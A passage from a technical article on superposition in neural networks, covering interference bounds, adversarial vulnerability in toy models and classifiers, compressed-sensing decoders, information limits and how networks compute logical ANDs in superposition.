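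In a test with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in the same circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. A layer that relies on correlations this way reads familiar combinations well but may misread unusual ones, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July".

Strong features also make weak ones harder to read. The variance of the interference is Σ zⱼ²/d, so one feature with value 10 adds as much as 100 features with value 1. For reading a feature of value z to within half that value, Σ zⱼ²/z² replaces k in the bound, and this ratio is largest for the weakest features. Rescaling the whole activation vector doesn't help, because it changes signal and interference by the same factor. Vompa found that activations in the language model Qwen3-4B had a few extremely large coefficients and many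 small ones, whereas those in an image model were more even.

A feature that is always on with a constant value does no harm, because it shifts each reading by a fixed amount that a bias can subtract. If a feature is on for half of all inputs, the bias can remove only the average shift. The remaining error affects the same features every time, those whose directions overlap most with that feature's direction.

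Some latents in sparse autoencoders are active this often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes 114 latents in a language model's final layer that raise or lower the probability of next tokens starting with a particular letter. Of these, 21 were active on more than a tenth of tokens. They were a fifth of all the latents that dense, so there were about 105 in total, and on average at least ten of those are active on each token. A calculation that gives every feature the same small probability p of being active doesn't account for this group.

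### Adversarial inputs

An adversary who knows the directions can choose active features whose overlaps all have the same sign. In the running example with random directions, the 26 features with the largest positive overlaps would raise the reading of an absent feature by about 1.7, compared with a typical error of 0.08. Li and colleagues note that the interference from such a choice grows in proportion to k, not √k.

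If the adversary can also activate features very slightly, sparsity offers no protection. Suppose the adversary changes every feature's value in proportion to its overlap with the target. In a tight frame the squares of those overlaps sum to about 243, so the reading moves by √243 ≈ 15.6 times the length of the change. Changes of about 0.00003 per feature are then enough to move the reading by 1/2. This resembles an adversarial example, where changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice cause a network to make a mistake.

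Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for this effect in toy autoencoders that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity and attacked each by adding perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. These toy results support a causal link in both directions between superposition and vulnerability, though the first experiment changed the data as well as the amount of superposition.

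Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. At a fixed number of active latents, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. Robust training could make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons, and Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in the classifier.

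Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated an effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation was spread over its latents. On simple tasks with ample network capacity, adversarial training could increase this number while improving robustness, but on harder tasks or in smaller networks it reduced the number. These results contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition, although the measure counts features in use and doesn't capture how their directions overlap.

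Classification layers allow a more direct test, because their weights contain a known direction for each class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first used a synthetic task with a linear bottleneck, in which the correct class is the one with the largest total input. They derived the most efficient attack, which changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference between the target and source class directions. Attacks found by gradient search matched it with cosine similarities of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

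The geometry also explained when an attack on one model worked on another. With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained models arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations made every model arrange its classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps to predict how each attack would affect the classes other than its source and target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The tightest bottleneck also cut accuracy on clean images from 89% to 59%, so the strongest correlation came from a poor classifier. The pattern also appeared without a bottleneck. Stronger penalties on large weights reduced the number of dimensions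 the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These experiments show that interference can be enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example depends on it.

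## What a nonlinear decoder and finite precision change

In the running example, no linear readout can handle more than 32 active features if it must keep errors below 1/2 on every combination. A decoder that computes in several steps can handle many more, because it can estimate which features are active and then remove their interference.

### Two rare features in one dimension

The example from Shi and colleagues of two features with opposite directions in one dimension is small enough to work out in full. Here h = z₁ − z₂, and the decoder returns ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. It fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², because h is then 0 and the decoder reports both as absent. Each feature's mean squared error is therefore p², and its variance is p(1 − p), so the decoder explains

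1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

of the variance, which is 99.9% at p = 0.001.

The best linear decoder explains a share of the variance in z₁ equal to the squared correlation between z₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is twice that, so the share is 1/2 at every p. Feature 1 is absent at h = −1 and usually absent at h = 0, but a straight line can't give the same output at both and a higher one at h = 1.

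The alternative is to give the whole dimension to feature 1 and always guess the average value for feature 2. The total error is then p(1 − p), compared with 2p² when the features share the dimension, so sharing is better when p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues put the break-even point at 1/2 because they guess zero for the dropped feature.

For worst-case inputs, however, the required width still grows roughly as k² even if the decoder adds a bias and an activation function to each dot product. A decoder that needs less width has to consider the features jointly.

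### Compressed sensing

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, so that h = Az. Since there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists z produce the same h. Compressed sensing selects one of them using the fact that few features are active.

For example, with the three directions at 120 degrees, if features 1 and 2 are active with value 1, clipped dot products return only 1/2 for each. The directions add up to zero, so the lists of feature values that fit h are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any number t. If values can't be negative, t is at least 0, and the correct list, (1, 1, 0), has the smallest total. If values can be negative, (0, 0, −1) also fits and has only one active feature, so the decoder would return it instead.

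Trying every active set is infeasible, because there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million. ℓ1 minimisation instead finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit h. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse list z if no nonzero v with Av = 0 has half or more of its total size (the sum of its entries' absolute values) in k entries. Any other list that fits can be written as z + v with Av = 0. Adding v lowers the sum of absolute values by at most the total size of v's entries on the active features, and raises it by the total size of v's entries on the inactive ones. Under the condition, the increase exceeds the decrease, so z has the smallest sum.

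The restricted isometry property guarantees this. A has the property for s-sparse lists, with distortion η, if

(1 − η)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + η)‖x‖²

for every s-sparse x. A short proof uses s = 5k. Take a v with Av = 0, let v₀ contain its k largest entries, and cut the rest into blocks v₁, v₂, … of 4k entries in decreasing order of size. Let T be the total size of the entries outside v₀.

- Since Av = 0, the vectors A(v₀ + v₁) and A(v₂ + v₃ + …) have the same length. The isometry property then gives √(1 − η)‖v₀ + v₁‖ ≤ √(1 + η)(‖v₂‖ + ‖v₃‖ + …).
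- No entry in a block is larger than the average entry of the block before it, so ‖v₂‖ + ‖v₃‖ + … is at most T/√(4k).
- The entries of v₀ have a total size of at most √k‖v₀‖, which is therefore at most ½√((1 + η)/(1 − η)) T.

This is less than T whenever η is below 0.6. Emmanuel Candès proved a sharper version that requires only s = 2k and η < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. His version also shows that small noise in h causes only small errors in the recovered values. Enrico Vompa cites it in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*.

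Random directions have this property at a modest width. For one fixed list, the chance that the squared length is off by more than a fraction η is at most about exp(−cdη²), for a constant c. To cover all s-sparse lists, we need to consider every possible active set and a fine grid of values on each. The logarithm of the number of cases is of order k log(m/k), so it is enough to have

d = O(k log(m/k))

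Garg and colleagues use this classical result as the benchmark for their bound on linear readouts. A dot-product readout has to cover a similar number of cases, but it also has to keep the interference in each reading below a fixed ε, and the typical interference grows as √(k/d). The isometry property only limits the error relative to the length of the whole sum, so the required dimension has one fewer factor of k.

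Computing η for a given set of directions is NP-hard, so we can't check directly whether a large trained layer meets the condition.

### Decoding in steps

Matching pursuit selects one feature at a time. It takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, picks the feature whose dot product is largest in absolute value, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what remains. The orthogonal version also refits the values of all selected features after each step.

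Subtracting strong features first helps a decoder detect weak ones. Suppose "French" has value 10, "dog" has value 1 and their directions have an overlap of −0.1. The dot product for "dog" is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, so a linear readout misses it. The dot product for "French" is 9.9. After the decoder subtracts 9.9 times the "French" direction, the reading for "dog" is 0.99. Refitting both values together then gives exactly 10 and 1.

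Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every k-sparse input exactly if (2k − 1)μ < 1. If the largest active value has size M, that feature's reading has size at least M(1 − (k − 1)μ), while an absent feature's reading has size at most Mkμ. The condition makes the active feature's reading larger, so the decoder picks an active feature, and the same argument applies to what remains. For the Kerdock directions, with μ = 1/64, this guarantees recovery of up to 32 active features. A dot-product readout handles at least as many, but matching pursuit also recovers their exact values. The Welch bound keeps μ close to 1/√d or above, so no guarantee of this kind can extend much beyond √d/2 active features.

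Iterative thresholding updates all the estimates at once. Starting from zero, it repeats

z ← T(z + Aᵀ(h − Az))

where T removes small values. Hard thresholding keeps the k largest entries in absolute value, and soft thresholding moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With unit-length directions, the number that T receives for feature i is

aᵢ · h − Σ zⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

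This is the tied readout minus the interference predicted from the current estimates. The first pass is therefore an ordinary dot-product readout with a threshold, and later passes correct it. In the 120-degree example with features 1 and 2 active, using a ReLU for T gives successive estimates of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for both features, while the estimate for feature 3 stays at zero.

With many overlapping directions, full-sized corrections can overshoot. The usual remedy divides each correction by the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. This eigenvalue is at least m/d, which is 244 in the running example, so progress can be slow. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun turned the procedure into a network with a fixed number of steps and trained its matrices. Later work proved that, for a fixed and suitable A, the error of such a network can shrink by a constant factor at each step.

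### How many active features this allows

The order-of-magnitude formula lacks the constants needed to give a number for the running example, but Donoho and Tanner (2005) found them for random Gaussian directions in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*. They considered the polytope whose corners are the points aᵢ and −aᵢ. ℓ1 minimisation recovers a set of active features with given signs, whatever the sizes of their values, if and only if the corresponding corners form a face of this polytope. The number of faces is therefore the number of patterns that the decoder can recover.

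When m is much larger than d and both are large, nearly all patterns are recoverable if

d ≥ 2k ln(m/d)

and every pattern is recoverable if

d ≥ 2e k ln(m/(d√π))

For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, these formulas give about 372 and 153 active features. The first number should be close, because Donoho and Tanner found that its formula nearly matched the exact threshold at similar ratios of d to m. The second is too high by an unknown amount, because its formula approaches the true threshold slowly from above.

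| Directions | Decoder | Inputs | Accuracy | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Tied dot products | Every combination | Errors below 1/2 | 5 |
| Kerdock | Tied dot products, shortened by 2% | Every combination | Errors below 1/2 | 32 |
| Random | Tied dot products, threshold 0.61 | Random active set, binary values | No mistakes, with 99% probability | About 45 |
| Random | ℓ1 minimisation | Every combination | Exact, without noise | At most about 153 |
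| Random | ℓ1 minimisation | Nearly all combinations | Exact, without noise | About 372 |

On typical inputs, both kinds of decoder need a width proportional to k, apart from logarithms, so the rise from 45 to 372 comes from smaller logarithmic factors. The growth rate changes from k² to k only when the decoder must handle every combination.

### Inputs that no decoder can separate

If two inputs give the same activations, no decoder can tell them apart. Two k-sparse lists differ by a list with at most 2k nonzero entries, so recovering every k-sparse list requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent. That is impossible when 2k exceeds d. Random directions satisfy the condition whenever 2k is at most d, so the absolute limit in the running example is 2,048 active features. Reaching it would require exact arithmetic and a search through all possible active sets.

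Carefully arranged directions can be much worse than random ones by this standard. In four dimensions, the Kerdock directions include the coordinate axes and vectors such as (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. These two vectors add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), as do the first two axes, so activating either pair of features gives the same h. In 4,096 dimensions, 64 of the axes have the same sum as 64 of the sign vectors. If a million Kerdock directions include both groups, no decoder can recover every combination of 64 active features. The directions that work best for dot products on every combination are therefore a poor choice for a decoder that searches for sparse explanations.

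### How much information the activations can hold

The limit of 2,048 applies when feature values can be any real numbers. If features are only on or off and the activations are exact, one dimension is enough for any number of features. For example, if feature i has the direction 2⁻ⁱ, the i-th binary digit of h after the point is 1 exactly when feature i is active. A single coordinate can then store any combination of a million features, but reading them back requires a million bits of precision.

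Real networks also keep different inputs apart in exact arithmetic. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activation vectors at the last token of a standard transformer with smooth activation functions. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is an analytic function of the network's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids the weights where it is zero. The researchers also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models.

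The theorem doesn't guarantee that the vectors are far enough apart to remain distinct after rounding, or that a later layer can easily read the features they contain. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly, but their algorithm used the activations at every token position and ran the model on candidate tokens until one matched.

With finite precision, we can count the distinguishable vectors. If each coordinate lies between −R and R and the decoder can distinguish values at least Δ apart, d coordinates can carry at most

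d log₂(1 + 2R/Δ)

bits. Naming k active features out of m takes log₂ C(m, k) bits, which is about 1,470 for k = 100 and m = 1,000,000. By comparison, 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, about 45 times as much. Even at one bit per coordinate, the limit would be 313 active features.

Random noise also limits how many bits the coordinates can carry. For Gaussian noise, Shannon's formula allows at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits per coordinate, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Carrying 1,470 bits in 4,096 coordinates requires S to be at least about 0.64, so the noise can be at most about 1.5 times as powerful as the signal. This limit assumes the best possible encoding and decoder, and an encoding that simply adds feature directions may work only with much less noise.

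Information is therefore rarely the tightest limit in the running example, but it can matter at very low precision. Identifying the 372 active features in the table takes about 4,770 bits, or 1.2 bits per coordinate, not counting any bits for their values.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a language model can extract from one vector. They kept the model's weights fixed and optimised a single input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 dimensions, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. The model can predict much of an ordinary text without help, so they also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. The average was about 4,870 bits for passages from books and 4,540 for random words, around 7% of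 the nominal 65,536. (The closeness to the 4,770 bits above is a coincidence.)

The result depends heavily on the decoder. Kuratov and colleagues obtained about 2,120 bits with Llama-3.2-1B but 790 with Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size. A better optimiser might also find vectors that carry more bits. The experiment used the whole model to decode a specially constructed input, so it doesn't measure what one layer can read from the previous layer's activations.

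### Whether a transformer could run such a decoder

Iterative thresholding consists of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, which are also the building blocks of a transformer. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a transformer that runs a learned version of the algorithm. Each measurement in the prompt consists of a known vector and its dot product with an unknown sparse list. In each layer, attention computes the correction to the current estimate of the list, and the neurons after it apply the soft threshold. With suitable weights, the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer.

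The construction differs from superposition inside a layer in two ways. It receives the measurements as separate tokens, while a layer in superposition has to decode the d numbers in one activation vector. Each token also holds a full estimate of the unknown list, which takes 2m + 2 dimensions for a list of m values. For a million features that is 2,000,002 dimensions, enough to give every feature its own dimension.

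The accuracy guarantee also requires the number of measurements to grow as k² log m, so it loses the main advantage of compressed sensing over dot products. This requirement may be a weakness of the proof, since the proof relies on small overlaps much as the guarantee for matching pursuit does.

Liu and colleagues also trained two 12-layer transformers on lists of 20 values, three of them nonzero, with ten measurements of each list. Both predicted a further measurement more accurately than standard iterative thresholding algorithms. When the nonzero values were always among the first ten positions, the transformers improved considerably, so they had learned to use that regularity. Training can therefore produce a good solver for small problems. But the experiments tested only the transformers' predictions, so they don't establish that the transformers had learned iterative thresholding.

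Vompa infers from the construction that language models can decode nonlinearly, and so could pack features too densely for standard sparse autoencoders, which read features in one step. The construction doesn't show this for a layer with far more features than dimensions, because such a layer has no room to hold an estimate of every feature. The neurons between a layer's two weight matrices add some room, but there are commonly only four per dimension, or 16,384 in the running example. A network of that size could still estimate a few thousand strong features and subtract their interference before reading weaker ones, which would give it part of the benefit of matching pursuit.

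## Why computing features takes more room than storing them

A decoder recovers values that the activations already carry, but a layer also has to compute new features from those values for later layers to use. The standard test case is logical AND. A neuron can compute the AND of "in French" and "about dogs" by adding their values, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per AND, covering every pair of the running example's million features would take about 500 billion neurons. Since few features are active at once, ANDs can share neurons, and the theoretical question is how much this sharing can reduce the number of neurons needed.

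### Counting the bits in the weights

When the tolerance and the number of active features are fixed, the number of dimensions needed to store features grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Computing them takes more room: Adler and Shavit's limit is O(n²/log n) features for a network with a fixed depth and n neurons per layer. The limit applies if, for each task in a suitable family, some choice of weights makes the network perform that task.

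In Adler and Shavit's main example, a task is an ordered list of m′ pairs of features, and the network must output the AND of each pair in that order. The architecture is the same for every task, so only the weights can determine which list the network computes. Adler and Shavit then imagine Alice and Bob agreeing on a task for each possible message. Alice sends Bob the weights for her task, and Bob runs the network on every input to identify the task. If the weights took fewer bits than the logarithm of the number of tasks, Alice could compress every message, which is impossible.

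Reordering a single list of m′ pairs already gives m′! tasks, so the weights must hold about m′ log₂(m′/e) bits. With a fixed number of n × n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the total number of bits is proportional to n². So n² must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′, which limits m′ to O(n²/log n).

In the running example, each entry in a list of ANDs must identify one of 500 billion pairs, which takes about 39 bits, so a list of a million ANDs takes 39 million bits. One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights holds 268 million bits, enough for at most 6.9 million ANDs. The bound therefore allows this matrix to compute a million new features, but would rule that out at 2 bits per weight, because the matrix would then hold only 34 million bits.

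The growth rate stays the same if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction of test inputs, provided it is below half. Adler and Shavit choose tasks whose outputs differ on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code, so Bob can still identify the closest task. If the list covers only a small share of all pairs, a network that always outputs zero is right on most inputs with two active features. The proof therefore uses only inputs that activate both members of a listed pair.

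### A limit on a family of tasks

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family. It doesn't limit any one specialised function, which may have a very short description. For example, "compute the AND of every pair, in alphabetical order" is a single task, so the weights don't need to encode which task was chosen.

Part of the bound also comes from requiring the outputs in a particular order. If any order is acceptable, an error-free list of a million ANDs in the running example takes about 20 million bits instead of 39 million. If errors are also allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only a bound proportional to m′, without the logarithmic factor.

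A trained language model computes one function, so the theorem doesn't directly limit how many features the model computes. Adler and Shavit suggest, as future work, applying the argument to the architecture before training. If every sufficiently different shuffle of an r-word training text produced a clearly different model, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits.

### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

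Adler and Shavit also designed networks that compute any such list with O(√m′ log m′) neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. This is within a factor of √log m′ of the minimum. The basic version allows at most two active inputs.

The network represents each input feature by a random set of neurons and reads it by averaging over that set. For each AND of two features, it reserves another random set, called an output channel, and sends both features there. Neurons in the channel receive 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is active and 0 if neither is. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a positive value only when both are active. The next layer averages over the channel, stores the result in a new random set of neurons and removes the remaining noise with thresholds. Later layers start from exact values, so errors don't build up with depth.

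The method needs about √m′ neurons because of noise. This is easiest to see in a simpler task it also solves, rearranging m features into a new order. Suppose each neuron belongs to each feature's set with probability p. A neuron then receives readings for about pm features, and each active feature adds about p to the reading of every absent one, so the noise at one neuron is about p²m per active feature. Adler and Shavit take p proportional to (log m)/n. With p = (ln m)/n, keeping this noise below 1/4 for a million features takes about 28,000 neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons is therefore too narrow for this method, even though its weights could hold enough bits.

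Activating a feature that contributes to many ANDs sends a signal to all of their output channels, which makes those channels noisy. The method therefore gives each feature that appears in more than m′^(1/4) outputs one reusable set of neurons, and it handles ANDs that combine a common input with a rare one separately. Allowing v active inputs adds a factor of order v2ᵛ log m, so the resources the method needs grow quickly as inputs become less sparse. Shi and colleagues report that a later study by Adler and others found patterns like output channels in small networks trained on AND formulas.

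### Making every pairwise AND readable

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the task of making the AND of every pair of features readable. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so that it is active only when at least two features in its subset are active. A linear readout reads the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons connected to both features.

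If both features are active, all of these neurons output at least 1. If just one is active, a neuron gives a false signal only when its inputs include another active feature. Connecting each neuron to fewer inputs makes false signals less common, but it also leaves fewer neurons connected to any given pair. Hänni and colleagues balance these effects with a connection probability of log² m/√n, where n is the number of neurons.

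For a fixed number of active features, they prove that the following numbers of neurons are enough:

| Task | Form of the inputs | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs, error below ε | One dimension per feature | O(log⁸ m/ε²) |
| All pairwise ANDs, error below ε | Superposition | √m/ε², times powers of log m |
| A circuit of many layers, each with m features | Superposition | m^(2/3), times powers of log m |

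There are about m²/2 ANDs, so even √m neurons are far fewer than the square root of the number of outputs. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound, because computing all pairs is one fixed task. The neuron count also leaves out the readout weights, and every pair has its own readout.

The logarithmic factors make these formulas useless at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when m is a million. With ε = 1/2 and no other constants, the formula for separate inputs gives 10¹¹ neurons, only a fivefold saving over one neuron per pair. With 4,096 neurons and natural logarithms, the prescribed connection probability would be about 3, which is impossible. For inputs in superposition, √m/ε² is 4,000 at ε = 1/2, so multiplying by even one factor of ln m would require more than 4,096 neurons.

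Much of this extra room comes from the proof rather than the task. Suppose every feature has its own input dimension and at most three of the million are active. If each neuron connects to about 11% of the inputs, adding up bounds on the chance of failure over all combinations shows that about 32,000 neurons are enough for an error below 1/2. With a fixed connection probability, the width grows only as log m when k and ε are fixed.

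Random weights can also make ANDs readable, even though they were not designed to compute them. Hänni and colleagues proved this for Gaussian weights, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. Their readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. If only one feature is active, the two groups have the same average output and cancel. If both are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group has a higher average output. A successful readout of an AND is therefore weak evidence that training built that AND or that later layers use it.

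Errors can grow quickly when one such layer feeds another, so the construction for deep circuits alternates AND layers with error-correction layers. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for similar correction by changing language models' activations. They modelled the response with an exponent p. At p = 2 the response can single out at most as many directions as there are dimensions, but higher values remove this limit. They found p above 2 for directions from sparse autoencoders and two other methods, but about 2 for random directions and principal components. This fits the prediction of error correction in superposition, though it doesn't establish which computation the correction protects.

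### Reading ANDs from random directions

Li and colleagues instead measure the room needed by counting the dimensions of the stored activation vector, and they give each AND its own neuron. They use the same random directions and active sets as in their analysis of single features, but the neuron for a pair adds the tied readings of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum would equal the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so the threshold must lie between 1 and 2.

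When ln k is much smaller than ln m, the required number of dimensions is as follows:

| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
| The chance that every output is right tends to one | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |

The two requirements differ because the ANDs share readings. Each reading has a typical error of √(k/d), so the typical error of the sum of two is √(2k/d). With a threshold of 3/2, a pair with one active feature gives a wrong output if its error exceeds 1/2. This happens with probability roughly exp(−d/(16k)). There are about km such pairs, so the expected number of mistakes becomes small only when d exceeds 16k ln(km), or about 16k ln m.

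But these km sums come from only m readings. The largest error among them is the largest error in an active feature's reading plus the largest in an absent feature's, which is about

√(k/d) × (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))

Keeping this below 1/2 requires about 8k ln m dimensions when ln k is small compared with ln m. With between 8k ln m and 16k ln m dimensions, a typical input therefore produces no mistakes. But the expected number of mistakes stays high because, on rare inputs, one active feature's reading is so high that its ANDs with a huge number of absent features are all wrong.

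Li and colleagues demonstrated this with k = 1,024 and m = k⁶⁴, a size they could simulate only by sampling the extreme readings directly. When they used 1.5 times as many dimensions as at the centre of the transition to error-free output, all 4,096 simulated inputs gave entirely correct outputs, yet the calculated expected number of mistakes was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

Raising the threshold towards 2 helps for the same reason as when reading single features. The threshold must now clear the sum of the two largest errors described above while staying below the sum of the two lowest active readings. This gives

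d ≈ k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))²

which approaches 2k ln m when k is small enough. If ln k is close to ln m, all four requirements approach 32k ln k, and neither the threshold nor the choice of criterion makes much difference.

The differences are also modest at the size of the running example. Applying Li and colleagues' distribution of readings to d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, we get about 14 active features at a threshold of 3/2 for at most a 1% chance of any mistake among all 500 billion ANDs. Requiring an expected number of mistakes below 0.01 reduces this to about 13. Raising the threshold to about 1.6 allows about 19 features at the same 1% limit, less than half the 45 for reading single features under the same conditions. If the ANDs must be right for every choice of active features, the required width grows as k² log m.

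The stored vector can be narrower if the network computes ANDs in two steps, first recovering every feature with a threshold and then using neurons to compute exact ANDs from the recovered values. If m = k⁴, this takes 18k ln k dimensions, while computing the ANDs directly from the stored vector takes 50k ln k. But the two-step method also needs room to hold all m recovered values.

### Whether training finds such circuits

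*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained small networks to compute every pairwise AND of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs active. In the circuit the networks learned, every neuron receives every input and contributes to every output, unlike in Hänni and colleagues' design. Each neuron's input weights take only two values, which in Newgas's representative example are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

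For any pair of inputs, this creates four groups of neurons, depending on which of the two weights each input has. If we ignore other inputs and use a bias of 0.05, neurons with positive weights for both inputs output 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25 when neither, one or both inputs are active, and the other groups respond differently. If we add the outputs of the groups in which the weights match, subtract those of the groups in which they differ and multiply by four, we get exactly 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other combinations of the four groups give other logical operations.

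Newgas estimates that the variance of the noise in this circuit scales as k²/n, where n is the number of neurons. The sparse design averages over far fewer neurons for each pair, so its noise falls more slowly as n grows. With about ten or more active inputs, the trained networks began to use cruder solutions, especially if they had no more neurons than inputs. One such solution estimated each AND as 0.4 times the sum of its two inputs.

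The experiment is a weak test of the sparse design because even the theoretical construction isn't sparse with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. Its prescribed connection probability at that size is about 0.67, using natural logarithms.

### The dispute over compressed computation

A simpler toy task led to a disagreement about whether training produces computation in superposition. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. They embedded the features along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection added the input to the neurons' output. With 50 neurons, the obvious strategy is to compute 50 features exactly and ignore the other 50. This gives an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature after dividing by how often each feature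 is active.

The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed more than 50 functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, because its solutions seemed to depend less on sparsity than expected.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 random directions were only nearly orthogonal, so the connection slightly mixed the features. The neurons had to correct for this by learning ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where the matrix M describes the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues could change M directly in an equivalent network without the residual connection.

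With the mixing matrix M set to zero, the network did no better than the obvious strategy on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. With random mixing matrices, the error fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased to about 0.03, then rose. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace associated with M's largest eigenvalues.

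These results strongly suggest that the network was gaining from the Mx term rather than computing extra ReLUs. The full mechanism is still unclear, because weights built by hand from M beat the obvious strategy but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the training objective. Their network again had 100 features and 50 neurons, and each feature was active 2% of the time. When trained on squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the others. It computed all 100 about equally well when they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The standard deviation of the error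 across features was then about 3% of the mean, compared with 99.9% under squared error. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 upward gave a similarly even result.

In the new solution, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. The output weights almost exactly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another feature with a combination of the same size, the second feature always became the strongest output. Given the list of combinations, three numbers described the weights well enough to bring the loss within 13% of the trained network's. The trained network's combinations don't seem special, because a designed set with small, even overlaps did about as well.

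The obvious strategy's fourth-power loss was 28 times the trained network's, and adding a constant offset to the ignored features' outputs reduced this only to 26 times. These ratios exaggerate the practical gain, because the fourth power heavily penalises ignoring a feature. The trained network was also inexact. When one feature was active, it returned only about 81% of a positive value, and returning less than the full value limits leakage into absent features. But the clean target and the tests on individual neurons make this much better evidence for computation in superposition than the original experiment.

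The choice of loss also affected interference in Borobia and colleagues' small networks. Networks trained on the fourth power came within 0.02% of the lower limit on average squared interference, while those trained on squared error had interference 18.6 to 32.3 times that limit. Language models are usually trained on neither loss, so these experiments don't settle how much language models compute in superposition. In their largest toy network, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim again found errors spread evenly across features, but they didn't check whether the network used the same code.

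## Measuring overlap in trained networks

The bounds on storing and computing features apply to any feature directions with the stated properties. Comparing a trained network with these bounds requires measuring the overlaps between its features, but nobody has a complete list of those features. Researchers instead measure the overlaps between directions they can extract. The conclusion can reverse depending on which directions they choose and which statistic they use to summarise the overlaps.

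### Choosing directions and comparing them

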